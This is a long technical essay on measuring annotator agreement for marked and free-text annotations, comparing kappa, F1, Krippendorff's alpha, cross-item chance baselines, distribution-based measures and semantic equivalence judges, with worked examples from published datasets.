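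*Social tagging in the life sciences* applies positive specific agreement to tags that users wrote for the same documents, because the number of negative cases was undefined. The score reasonably describes how much the tags overlapped, but it doesn't show that the overlap exceeded chance, since some tags are popular on many documents. Estimating chance overlap for written text requires other data, such as scores from comparing answers to different items (a cross-item baseline).

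Marked text has a milder form of the same problem. Annotators rarely highlight "of" by itself, and two people who picked nouns at random would overlap more than two who picked any words at random. Kappa computed on words treats chance agreement as random picks from all the words, so it probably corrects too little for chance.

### Objections to F1

In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) considers F1 unsuitable for most purposes. In *Evaluation*, Powers (2020) objects that F1 ignores true negatives and does not correct for chance.

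The objection about chance seems more serious. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) includes a table with a = 75, b = 25, c = 75 and d = 25. One rater chose 100 of the 200 items and the other chose 150, so we would expect them to share 75 by chance, and they did share 75. Kappa is 0, but F1 is 0.60. F1 has no fixed value that means "no better than chance", so a reader can't judge an F1 of 0.60 without knowing how much the annotators marked.

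Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, chose kappa over F1 for this reason. They compared the words that people and language models marked as reasons for a classification, and some of their texts averaged only 15 to 18 tokens. Their choice makes sense for short texts, where a few marks can cover much of the sentence. In a long article with few marks, chance-level F1 is close to zero, so the objection matters little in practice.

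The usual reply to the objection about negatives is that most of them are trivial, so annotators don't deserve credit for a thousand words that nobody would have marked. Silveira and Siqueira favour a coefficient called G, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total. In the example with d = 1,000, G is 0.98. It would also be 0.98 if each annotator had marked five words with none in common, so it is a poor choice for sparse markings.

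Some agreed negatives do involve judgement. Under the guidelines for *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, annotators were supposed to leave statements from inherently reliable sources, such as the World Health Organization, unmarked, but they applied the rule inconsistently. F1 doesn't count it as agreement when two annotators both correctly leave such a statement unmarked. A benchmark builder could list the borderline statements in advance and compute kappa on those alone.

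### Kappa and rare categories

Kappa has a weakness of its own, the prevalence problem: it depends heavily on how common each category is. Suppose two annotators mark the same number of words in a 100-word passage and disagree on ten words:

| Words each annotator marked | Marked by both | Marked by neither | Percent agreement | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
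| 50 | 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Kappa is highest when marked and unmarked words are equally common. It is the same in the first and last rows because swapping the labels "marked" and "unmarked" doesn't affect it. F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.94 because it measures agreement only on the marked words.

A low kappa may reflect real disagreement even when researchers attribute it to the prevalence problem. Fettach and De Bie's annotators also recorded whether each article contained each trigger. For the bandwagon effect, they agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, but kappa was only 0.23, which Fettach and De Bie attribute to kappa's known sensitivity to rare categories. One annotator had found the trigger in three articles and the other in four, so with five disagreements they must have agreed on only one positive article. The other 44 agreements were on articles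 in which neither found the trigger. F1 ignores those articles and is 2/7, or 0.29, only slightly higher than kappa.

Similarly, annotators of *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts annotated for cause and effect, agreed 98% of the time on whether a causal relation stayed within one sentence, but kappa was 0.55. If both annotators used the rarer label equally often, these figures imply an F1 of about 0.56 for that label. When annotators often disagree about where a rare label applies, kappa and F1 both tend to be low, while percent agreement stays misleadingly high.

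Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa behaves this way because it is close to a reliability coefficient, which measures how well annotators tell items apart. That ability is hard to demonstrate when nearly all the items are alike. The manual for GATE, a set of text-processing tools, recommends reporting positive and negative specific agreement alongside kappa, so that readers can see which category the annotators disagreed on.

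For marked text, prevalence also depends on how much of the surrounding text the builder includes. Kappa for the same marks was 0.47 with ten unmarked words and 0.80 with a thousand. A builder can therefore raise kappa by scoring whole articles instead of only the sentences that contain marks, and should say which text they scored.

### Datasets that report both kinds of score

Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, asked people to highlight the parts of a passage that answered a query. In an example with three workers, Fleiss' kappa indicated poor agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha was similar. They preferred Jaccard similarity because they wanted to measure how far the highlights overlapped and regarded kappa and alpha as all-or-nothing. But kappa also gives partial credit if each word or character is a separate item. A poor kappa could mean that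 the workers' highlights overlapped little more than expected by chance.

Their Jaccard score divides the text that all the workers chose by the text that any of them chose. Among experienced crowd workers, it was 0.18 for five people working on whole paragraphs and 0.47 for three people working on single sentences. Łajewska and Balog warn against comparing the two tasks, because workers are much more likely to choose the same text within one sentence. Two people who each highlight half a sentence at random would have an expected Jaccard score of about 0.33, compared with 0.05 if each highlights a tenth of a paragraph. Kappa is designed to remove this effect. The number of workers also affects the score, since five people rarely all choose the same words. When text chosen by any two workers counted as agreement, the scores were 0.73 for paragraphs and 0.76 for sentences.

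Published kappa and F1 figures may also use different units. In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark medical terms in 70 abstracts, and reported an F1 of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.811. The F1 is for whole terms with exact boundaries and types, while the kappa is for individual tokens, so the similar scores are not necessarily an example of the convergence that Hripcsak and Rothschild described. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) describes kappa as more sensitive than F1 to where a passage starts and stops. That is true of the F1 used in that paper, which counts two passages as a match if they overlap enough, but token F1 is also sensitive to boundaries because it falls with each extra or missing word.

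A better comparison comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark that combines several datasets in which people marked the evidence for an answer. It gives human agreement on six of them:

| Dataset | Average tokens per document | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 0.618 | 0.617 |
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 0.712 | 0.799 |
| FEVER | 327 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| MultiRC | 303 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
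| CoS-E | 28 | 0.619 | 0.654 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 0.743 | 0.799 |

The share of text marked explains the gap between F1 and kappa better than document length does. The gap mostly widens as documents get shorter, as the formula suggests, but it is widest for the movie reviews, which are fairly long. Solving the formula for p, the share marked, gives roughly 30% for the movie reviews, 22% for e-SNLI and about 8% for MultiRC. These estimates are rough because the scores are averages and the formula assumes that both sides marked equal amounts. For BoolQ, kappa is slightly higher than F1, which is impossible for a single table, so the two averages presumably treat some documents differently, such as those with no marks.

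Both scores are probably too high for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. In the example where two annotators share 20 words and each marks five others, their F1 against each other is 0.80. If a word needs both votes to count, each annotator's F1 against the majority is 0.89.

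## How overlap scores are corrected for chance when annotators write text

Answers to different questions usually share more than common words such as "of". Answers about the same document repeat its names and topics, and people who write full sentences often use the same stock phrases, such as "the author argues that". An overlap score can therefore be well above zero even when two annotators disagree about everything the question asked. Written answers have no shared passage in which to count unmarked words, so a benchmark builder has to estimate this chance overlap from answers to other items.

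### The cross-item baseline

The cross-item baseline is the average overlap between answers to different items. To compute it, a builder scores one annotator's answer to each item against the other annotator's answers to all the other items, and averages the results. If s is the average overlap on the same item and b is the baseline, the corrected score is:

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

The corrected score has the same form as kappa. It is 0 when answers to the same item overlap no more than answers to different items, and 1 when the annotators' answers are identical.

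An average token F1 of 0.62 becomes a corrected score of 0.50 / 0.88, or 0.57, if the questions cover unrelated topics and the baseline is 0.12. If all the questions concern one document, the baseline might be 0.35, and the same F1 becomes 0.27 / 0.65, or 0.42.

Many benchmarks have several questions on each document, so the builder can pair answers within a document or across documents. If the question already names the topic, two answers that share the topic word show little agreement, so the builder should pair answers within the document. If the task is to summarise the document, identifying its topic is part of the work, so pairs from different documents make more sense.

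Neither baseline fully corrects for overlap in words taken from the question. Asked why the council closed the bridge, one annotator may write "the council closed the bridge because of cracks" and another "the council closed the bridge because of cost". Their token F1 is 0.83, although they give different reasons. Answers to other questions are less likely to contain "council", "closed" and "bridge" together, so both baselines subtract too little. Deleting the question's words from both answers before scoring lowers the F1 to 0.67, and the remaining overlap is "because of", which answers to other "why" questions also contain.

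A baseline taken from other people's text can also be too low. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a metric of the same name that compares words by their embeddings, so related words get some credit. Its standard rescaling uses the formula above, with b set to the average score of a million random pairs of sentences from the web. *RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics for answers to Reddit questions, found that raw BERTScore ranged from 85.3% to 86.6% for real pairs and was 84.2% when the answers were shuffled among the questions. After rescaling, real pairs scored 19.8% to 26.6%, but shuffled pairs still scored 13.8%, presumably because Reddit replies resemble one another more than random web sentences do. With the shuffled pairs as the baseline, the corrected scores would be about 7% to 15%. *RECOM* recommends reporting the random baseline next to the score.

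### The same correction in alpha and soft kappa

Krippendorff's alpha makes this correction in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between annotations of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between annotations paired without regard to item. An overlap score becomes a distance when subtracted from 1. If the distance is 1 − F1, then D_o is 1 − s. If D_e comes from the cross-item baseline, it is 1 − b, so:

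alpha = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − b) = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Artstein and Poesio explain that alpha can use almost any distance because its formula needs only the distances between pairs of labels. It began as a comparison of variances for numerical labels, with the squared difference between two labels as their distance, but researchers can substitute other distances. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) uses 1 − MASI for sets of emotion labels, and *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) uses distances between graphs that represent narratives.

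Wullschleger and colleagues reach the same correction by starting from kappa. Their "soft" kappa replaces exact matching with a score from 0 to 1 for how close two answers are to being equivalent, which can be an overlap score or a model's estimate. Observed agreement is the average score over answers to the same item. Chance agreement is the expected score when one answer is drawn at random from each annotator, and the usual kappa formula combines the two. Soft kappa is a form of weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968 for cases where some confusions between categories are worse than others. In Cohen's version the researcher fixes the categories and weights in advance, whereas in soft kappa the weights come from the equivalence measure.

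### Which pairs count as chance

These methods differ mainly in which pairs of answers they use to estimate chance overlap. A small example shows the effect. Two annotators answer three questions about a report on an earthquake:

| Question | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | movement along the coastal fault | the coastal fault moved |
| What did it damage? | the coastal road and two bridges | two bridges and a road |
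| Who had to leave? | families living along the coastal road | families near the road |

With articles removed, token F1 for every combination of A's and B's answers is:

| | B: cause | B: damage | B: people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: cause** | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: damage** | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| **A: people** | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The diagonal holds the answers to the same question, which average 0.65. The estimate of chance overlap depends on the rule for drawing pairs:

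| Pairs used to estimate chance | Chance overlap | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each annotator, different items (simple cross-item baseline) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Any two answers to different items (Braylan and colleagues' version of alpha) | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Any two separate answers (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| One answer from each annotator, any items (soft Cohen's kappa) | 0.33 | 0.49 |
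| Any two answers, including an answer with itself (soft Fleiss' kappa) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The five corrected scores differ mostly because some chance estimates include pairs of answers that have little to do with chance. Krippendorff's alpha and both soft kappas include some pairs of answers to the same item, and soft Fleiss' kappa also compares answers with themselves, which always gives 1. Such pairs are common when there are only three items. With 100 items and the same average overlaps, they would be rare, and all five corrected scores would lie between 0.57 and 0.59.

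The small difference that remains comes from annotators' habits. Annotator A uses "coastal" in every answer, so A's answers overlap with one another more than with B's. Three of the rules count pairs of answers from the same annotator and two do not. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling all annotators when the aim is to show that other annotators would produce similar data, which favours alpha over Cohen's kappa. They also show that the difference shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

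Squaring the distances matters more. Krippendorff (2011) squares the differences in the formula in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, while Braylan and colleagues average the distances without squaring them. In the earthquake example, squaring 1 − F1 raises alpha from 0.51 to 0.74, because it shrinks the small distances between answers to the same question proportionally more than the large distances between unrelated answers. Adding items does not remove this effect, so benchmark builders who report alpha on an overlap score should say whether they squared the distances.

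### Estimating chance overlap by shuffling

The number of comparisons in the full table grows with the square of the number of items, so two annotators with 1,000 answers each require a million comparisons. That is manageable for token F1, but in Wullschleger and colleagues' tests, language models that judged equivalence processed fewer than two pairs per second.

The program estimates chance agreement by permutation. It keeps one annotator's answers in order, shuffles the other's, scores the new pairs and repeats. With 100 answers from each annotator, three shuffles take 300 comparisons, while scoring every possible pair would take 10,000. When there are fewer than 1,000 possible pairs, the program scores them all and calculates chance agreement exactly.

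A random shuffle leaves one answer in its original place on average, however many answers there are. Shuffling therefore estimates the average of the whole table, including the diagonal, which is the average used in soft kappa. Estimating the cross-item baseline instead requires shuffles that leave no answer in place, which *RECOM* used.

### What the distance has to satisfy

Chance disagreement is calculated by comparing annotations of unrelated items, so the distance measure must be meaningful for those comparisons. Skjærholt (2014), in *A chance-corrected measure of inter-annotator agreement for syntax*, ruled out several standard measures for comparing syntax trees because they require both trees to analyse the same sentence. Intersection over union on word positions has a similar problem, since the fifth word of one passage doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another.

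Skjærholt also requires the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two answers can't be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The distance 1 − F1 violates it. "Wet" and "road" are at distance 1, but each is only 1/3 from "wet road", for a sum of 2/3. The Jaccard distance satisfies the inequality, and in this example the sum is exactly 1. But calculating alpha doesn't use the triangle inequality. Artstein and Poesio require only that identical annotations have a distance of zero, and call symmetry useful. Braylan and colleagues assume the inequality but say that they did not study whether alpha needs it. Violating the inequality therefore does not seem a good reason to avoid token F1.

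### Alpha on crowdsourced translations

Braylan and colleagues tested alpha on seven kinds of annotation, from boxes drawn on images to ranked lists. For free text, they used 250 Japanese sentences that 70 crowd workers, mostly native Japanese speakers, had translated into English, giving 2,490 translations. For each of four distance measures, they compared distances between translations of the same sentence with distances between translations of different sentences. Alpha was 0.28 with Levenshtein distance (edit distance, counted in words), 0.18 with BLEU, 0.17 with GLEU and 0.45 with BERTScore.

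They had expected the opposite order for the first three, with GLEU best because it suits single translated sentences and edit distance worst because it ignores how language works. The simpler measure also did better on the image boxes, where alpha was 0.69 for the distance between the corners of the boxes and 0.51 for a more refined measure of how far the boxes overlapped.

Alpha can favour a cruder distance because it depends only on the ratio of two averages. Two good translations of a sentence often have few long runs of words in common, so the BLEU distance between them is large. If this distance averages 0.80, and the distance between unrelated translations averages 0.98, alpha is 1 − 0.80/0.98, or 0.18. Edit distances are smaller for both kinds of pair. With averages of 0.62 and 0.86, alpha is 0.28. (These averages are invented to match the published alphas.) BLEU might still separate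 the two kinds of pair more reliably, because nearly all unrelated translations would lie close to 0.98, while edit distances between them could vary widely.

Sentence length may also have raised alpha. Braylan and colleagues don't mention dividing their edit distance by length. If they used the raw number of edits, a translation of a short sentence would be far from a translation of a long one just because of the extra words. That would increase the expected distance, and therefore alpha.

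Skjærholt's experiments show how strongly such details can affect alpha. Skjærholt took 100 Norwegian sentences with syntax trees and randomly changed the words' grammatical labels and the links between words. One version of the distance subtracted the difference in size between two trees from the number of edits. This made many unrelated trees look alike, so D_e was low and each error lowered alpha a lot. Alpha fell to 0.16 when each label and each link had a 10% chance of being changed. Another version divided the edits by the combined size of the trees, which raised D_e relative to the errors. With this version, alpha was still 0.15 after Skjærholt changed every label and link at random. Depending on the distance, almost the same alpha could therefore come from slightly damaged annotations or completely scrambled ones.

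### Where the 0.667 and 0.8 cut-offs come from

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories to draw conclusions from them. Krippendorff had remarked that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, assuming that kappa and similar measures behaved enough like alpha. According to Artstein and Poesio, the 0.667 cut-off was "highly tentative and cautious" in the original, and Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as a low standard.

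The cut-offs therefore came from experience with categories and one use of the data. They cause problems even with ordinary ratings. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to a dozen items. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as unrelated categories and 0.85 if treated as points on a numerical scale, so the same data can fall below or above the 0.8 cut-off.

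The range is much wider for text. Artstein and Poesio asked annotators to mark the part of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Comparing the marked words gave an alpha of 0.45 with a Jaccard distance and 0.55 with a Dice distance. Comparing the position of the first marked word within the whole dialogue gave 0.998, because annotators nearly always marked something close to "that", so their differences were tiny relative to the length of the dialogue. When positions were measured from the word "that" itself, alpha fell to 0.167 for the start of the passage and 0.122 for the end. These results show that the size of the excess over chance can't be judged without knowing the measure, even though kappa always measures how far agreement exceeds chance, which is why Wullschleger and colleagues consider it interpretable with any equivalence measure.

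The alpha cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.667 are usually too strict for overlap scores, because alpha reaches 1 only if the annotators write the same words. The paired clarifying questions in *A Small Model Asks Better* offered the same options in different words and had a token F1 of 0.774. Subtracting chance overlap can only lower that figure, so they would fall below 0.8 whatever the baseline. The documentation for Toloka's *crowdkit.metrics.data._classification.alpha_krippendorff*, which computes alpha with any distance the user supplies, gives both cut-offs without restricting them to categories, which can encourage users to apply them to overlap scores.

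Reidsma and Carletta also doubt that a single threshold can work, even for categories. They simulated annotators' errors, trained a classifier on the resulting labels, and tested it on both the flawed labels and the true ones. The classifier learned to ignore random errors and did better on the true labels than on the flawed ones. But when the simulated annotator overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, which made its accuracy on the flawed labels misleadingly high. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the pattern to be learned was weak. For free-text answers, the equivalent would be annotators who all copy the same misleading phrase from the source.

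### Comparing distributions instead of averages

Braylan and colleagues propose two measures that compare the full range of distances instead of the averages. To show why this matters, they invent two datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33, although only one would convince most people that the annotators agreed. In that dataset, the distances between annotations of the same item and the distances between annotations of different items are each tightly clustered, and the two sets are almost completely separate. In the other, the distances for the same item vary so much that they largely overlap with the distances for different items.

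Braylan and colleagues' first measure, sigma, is the share of same-item distances that fall below a threshold, set so that only 5% of cross-item distances fall below it. They estimate the threshold from a smoothed curve. If the distance between two people's translations of the same sentence is below the threshold, the pair counts as distinguishable from chance. Annotators whose answers had nothing to do with the items would get a sigma of about 0.05, not 0.

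The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure (KS) finds the distance at which the two sets differ most:

KS = the largest value, over all distances x, of (share of same-item distances up to x) − (share of cross-item distances up to x)

KS is the largest gap, at any distance, between the share of same-item distances and the share of cross-item distances at or below it. For example, if 80% of same-item distances and 4% of cross-item distances are 0.9 or less, the gap at 0.9 is 0.76. Braylan and colleagues describe the reported figure as one minus the p-value of a statistical test. With this many distances, that would be almost exactly 1 for every row below, so the published figures appear to be the largest gap instead.

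For the translations, the results were:

| Distance | Alpha | Sigma | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| GLEU | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Both new measures rank the distance functions in the expected order. GLEU had the lowest alpha, yet 81% of its same-sentence distances were below the 5% point. Braylan and colleagues suggest choosing the distance function with the highest KS and reporting its sigma as a lower bound on how much of the data differs from chance.

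They also found that sigma can be misleading when many distances are bunched at one end of the scale, which is likely with short answers. If fewer than 5% of pairs of answers to different questions have any word in common, one shared word is enough to put a pair below the 5% point. "Treaty of 1912" and "treaty of 1921" would fall below it, although they give different dates.

### How strong the case for sigma and KS is

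The main evidence for the new measures is that they rank distances in the expected order, which Braylan and colleagues took from earlier literature. They expected BERTScore to come first because it had matched human judgements of translation quality better than other metrics. They had no independent record of which workers' translations agreed in meaning, so the experiment can't show that BERTScore measured agreement best. The expected order also didn't always hold. For syntax trees, Skjærholt had favoured the raw edit distance, and alpha also ranked it first, at 0.877. KS ranked the version divided by size first, by 0.999 to 0.991, though a gap that small may mean little.

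Another problem with using KS to choose a distance is that topic words may be enough to get a high score. KS is high when a distance can tell whether two answers belong to the same item. Suppose two annotators answer the same question with "The mayor approved the plan" and "The mayor rejected the plan". A distance that recognised only topics would separate both from answers about earthquakes, so it could get an excellent KS without detecting that they contradict each other.

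Wullschleger and colleagues provide a more direct test with two medical datasets in which free-text descriptions also come with standard labels. They computed agreement on the labels and checked how closely each measure could recover it from the text. On captions of skin conditions, sigma with Jaccard similarity was 0.39, against 0.42 for the labels. On radiologists' descriptions of chest X-rays it was 0.05, against 0.37. Since 0.05 is what chance alone would produce, sigma showed no agreement between radiologists whose labels agreed well above chance. A high KS did not reliably identify the better distance, either. On the X-rays, one language-model measure had a KS of 0.49 but gave a soft kappa of 0.12, while another had a KS of 0.39 and gave 0.31. The labels gave 0.37. Two datasets are not many, but they are a stronger test than an assumed ranking. (Wullschleger and colleagues also ran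 controlled experiments with medical synonyms.)

Even a perfect test against chance would show only whether annotators agree more than they would by chance. Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen's 1960 remark that knowing only that kappa is beyond chance is "trivial", because researchers usually expect much more. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call the comparison with chance irrelevant to reliability and ask instead whether the data fall too far short of perfect agreement. In their example, five observers rated newspaper articles with an alpha of 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the ratings many times and estimated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80, but only about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. Whether the data are acceptable therefore depends on the minimum alpha the researcher needs.

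Free-text answers can't meet that standard directly, because nobody knows which overlap score corresponds to perfect agreement. According to Braylan and colleagues, a high sigma makes widespread spam or confusion unlikely and a low sigma calls for further investigation, but neither shows whether the annotations are good enough to use. This is still useful in a pilot study. The pairs that fail the sigma test are also a sensible place to start reading, since they include any answers that a worker pasted into the wrong item or wrote without looking at the item.

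## What paraphrase does to overlap scores

Correcting for chance does not change which words count as a match. Two annotators who give the same answer in different words still appear to disagree, and two whose answers differ in one decisive word still appear to agree. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, found both errors in SQuAD when they compared models' answers with human reference answers:

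| What the question asked | Reference answer | Model's answer | Token F1 | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who Tesla thought would run the world | women | Queen Bees | 0 | Yes |
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806 | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| How far sea levels will rise by 2100 | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| What else is typical of Southern California's weather | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
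| Which teachers are retiring the most | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
| How NP and co-NP are believed to relate | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |

"Queen Bees" was Tesla's metaphor for women, so anyone who has read the passage can see that the two answers mean the same thing. NP, co-NP and P are classes of computational problems, and the model's answer is about the wrong two of them, but the two answers share five of their six tokens, which gives an F1 of 10/12, or 0.83 (the paper prints 0.84). No F1 threshold could separate the equivalent pairs from the others, because the equivalent pair at 0.80 scores between two pairs that are not equivalent.

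### How often different words mean the same

Bulian and colleagues took answers from reading-comprehension models built between 2016 and 2020 and excluded those that matched a reference answer exactly. Raters saw the question, the passage and both answers, and judged whether the model's answer gave at least as much relevant information as the reference, without misleading or excessive additions. They gave 23,260 ratings and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. When several people rated the same pair, two randomly chosen ratings agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84.

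Most of the completely different answers had no words in common with the reference. Among pairs with any overlap, however, answers with a low F1 were about as likely to be equivalent to the reference as answers with a high F1. Treating every pair with an F1 above 0.5 as equivalent classified 76% of test pairs correctly, and a better threshold raised this to 83%.

The 55% figure does not apply to pairs of annotators. It depends on how often the models were wrong, and it was lower for the weakest model. Raters also accepted a model's answer if it improved on the reference, but when two annotators are compared, neither answer is the reference. The formula still behaves the same way for annotators, because it gives the same words the same score whoever wrote them.

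Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, because they compared human answers with each other. They labelled 942 pairs of answers to the same SQuAD questions as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent. In 566 of these pairs, the two answers had no words in common. They selected pairs by F1, so this is not the rate at which annotators paraphrase one another. One of their examples of an equivalent pair is "UV" and "ultraviolet".

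When the answers shared some words, F1 had a correlation of 0.60 with the human labels, and BLEU had 0.18. A language model that read both answers together reached 0.75. When the answers shared no words, F1 was 0 for every pair, so it could not distinguish answers with the same meaning from answers with different meanings. The model's correlation on these pairs was 0.56, close to the 0.61 that Risch and colleagues report for human labellers. An F1 of 0 between two annotators is therefore not evidence that they disagreed, but it is a reason to read their answers.

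### How the two errors combine

Missed paraphrases lower an average score and false matches raise it. Let k be the share of items on which two annotators mean the same thing, e their average overlap on those items, and n their average overlap on the items where they disagree. With b as the cross-item baseline, the corrected score is:

corrected score = [k × e + (1 − k) × n − b] / (1 − b)

If annotators always used the same words when they agreed, e would be 1. If their answers overlapped no more when they disagreed than answers to unrelated questions do, n would equal b. If both were true, the corrected score would equal k.

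Real answers meet neither condition. Suppose e is 0.60 because annotators paraphrase, n is 0.50 because conflicting answers to the same question share vocabulary, and b is 0.10. A pair of annotators who agree on 80% of the items then gets a corrected score of 0.53, and a pair who agree on 30% gets 0.48. The scores are nearly the same, far too low for the 80% pair and far too high for the 30% pair. The baseline can't fix this because it comes from answers to different questions.

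### Medical synonyms with a known kappa

Wullschleger and colleagues tested whether semantic equivalence measures, which estimate whether two texts mean the same, can recover agreement that different wording hides. They compared these measures with word overlap and with edit distance counted in characters. There were three kinds:

- Embedding measures use the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings.
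- Entailment models estimate how likely it is that one text follows from another. The score is the geometric mean of the estimates in both directions, so it is high only if each text implies the other.
- Language-model judges answer the same question about entailment. One version used the probability the model gave to "yes" against "no", and the other had the model write out a probability.

The researchers used four medical vocabularies to simulate annotators whose true kappa was known. ICD-11 covers diseases, MeSH indexes biomedical papers and MedDRA covers side effects, and all three list alternative names for each concept. NCIt, a cancer thesaurus, has definitions from different sources for the same concept, each typically one to three sentences long.

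The researchers drew 100 concepts and gave each of the two simulated annotators a random synonym for every concept. They replaced some of the second annotator's concepts with unrelated ones to reach a chosen level of agreement. Since they knew which concept each text expressed, they could calculate the true kappa. They compared it with the soft kappa (kappa with partial credit for similar answers) that each measure produced from the texts alone. They did this for 30 sets of concepts, and for another 15 in which each annotator gave lists of two to five concepts.

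The best embedding measures, entailment models and language-model judges came closer to the true kappa than exact matching, word overlap or edit distance did. The weaker ones were no better than edit distance. On lists of concepts, word overlap and edit distance remained competitive, probably in part because many of the listed synonyms are just alternative spellings that share most of their letters.

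Nearly every measure was less accurate when true agreement was high, which follows from the formula above. Unrelated replacements make n equal to b, so the corrected score becomes k × (e − b) / (1 − b), a fixed fraction of the true agreement. Paraphrase therefore lowers scores most for careful annotators, whose true agreement is high. If the fraction is 0.60, a true kappa of 0.20 comes out as 0.12 and a true kappa of 0.90 comes out as 0.54.

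### Near misses

Unrelated concepts are easy to tell apart, but annotators who disagree usually give related answers. Wullschleger and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three harder kinds of replacement: a neighbouring concept (such as type 1 diabetes for type 2), a more general one (such as "diabetes" for either), and one with a similar spelling.

With ICD-11 terms, all three kinds considerably increased the error of the embedding measures but did not significantly change that of most other measures. The researchers attribute this to embeddings capturing similarity rather than equivalence. Developers train them to place related texts, such as "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes", close together.

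An entailment model trained on medical text had a similar problem with the longer NCIt definitions. Judges that used the probability of "yes" stayed stable but were never among the most accurate. One general-purpose judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was stable and accurate when it wrote out its probability. However, the entailment models were 80 to 100 times faster than Qwen3.5-9B, and the embedding measures were over 1,000 times faster.

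### Real medical descriptions

Wullschleger and colleagues also calculated each measure's soft kappa on the skin captions and X-ray descriptions with which they tested sigma and KS. The captions covered 336 images, with each source of captions treated as an annotator, and up to five radiologists described each of the 109 X-rays. Agreement on the standard labels again served as the true value:

| Measure | Kappa on skin captions | Kappa on chest X-rays |
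|---|---|---|
| **Standard labels (true value)** | **0.19** | **0.37** |
| Exact match | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Edit distance in characters | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Embeddings (Qwen3) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Entailment, medical model | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Entailment, general model | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Judge, probability of "yes" (MedGemma) | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Judge, probability of "yes" (Qwen3.5) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
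| Judge, written probability (MedGemma) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Judge, written probability (Qwen3.5) | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Word overlap and edit distance detected almost none of the agreement between the radiologists, and embeddings detected about half. The general entailment model missed most of it. The medical entailment model came fairly close to the actual level but overstated agreement on the skin captions by half. MedGemma, a small medical language model, overstated agreement on both datasets when it wrote out its probabilities.

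Wullschleger and colleagues conclude that the best measures are accurate enough to use in practice, with errors between 0.005 and 0.065. That seems optimistic, because the best measure differed between the two datasets. MedGemma's probability of "yes" was off by 0.005 on the skin captions and by 0.26 on the X-rays. A builder without labels can't know which error to expect. Only the medical entailment model and Qwen3.5's written probability had errors below 0.10 on both datasets.

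The comparison has other limits. The researchers tested two models of each kind and kept the language models small because estimating chance agreement takes many comparisons. The labels are also an imperfect standard, since a radiologist could tick a finding without describing it.

### What a cosine of 0.95 shows

*Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies* reports cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 on its two tasks, which it says suggest that annotators agreed strongly on meaning. The edit rate between the same texts, which is the number of changes relative to length, was 0.34 on the first task and 0.36 on the second.

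The annotators all edited the same existing text. In the first task, a language model had written a research question for each of 15 charts from medical reviews, and four annotators corrected it where necessary. In the second, they clarified the names of the treatments that each chart compared. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the text they all started with.

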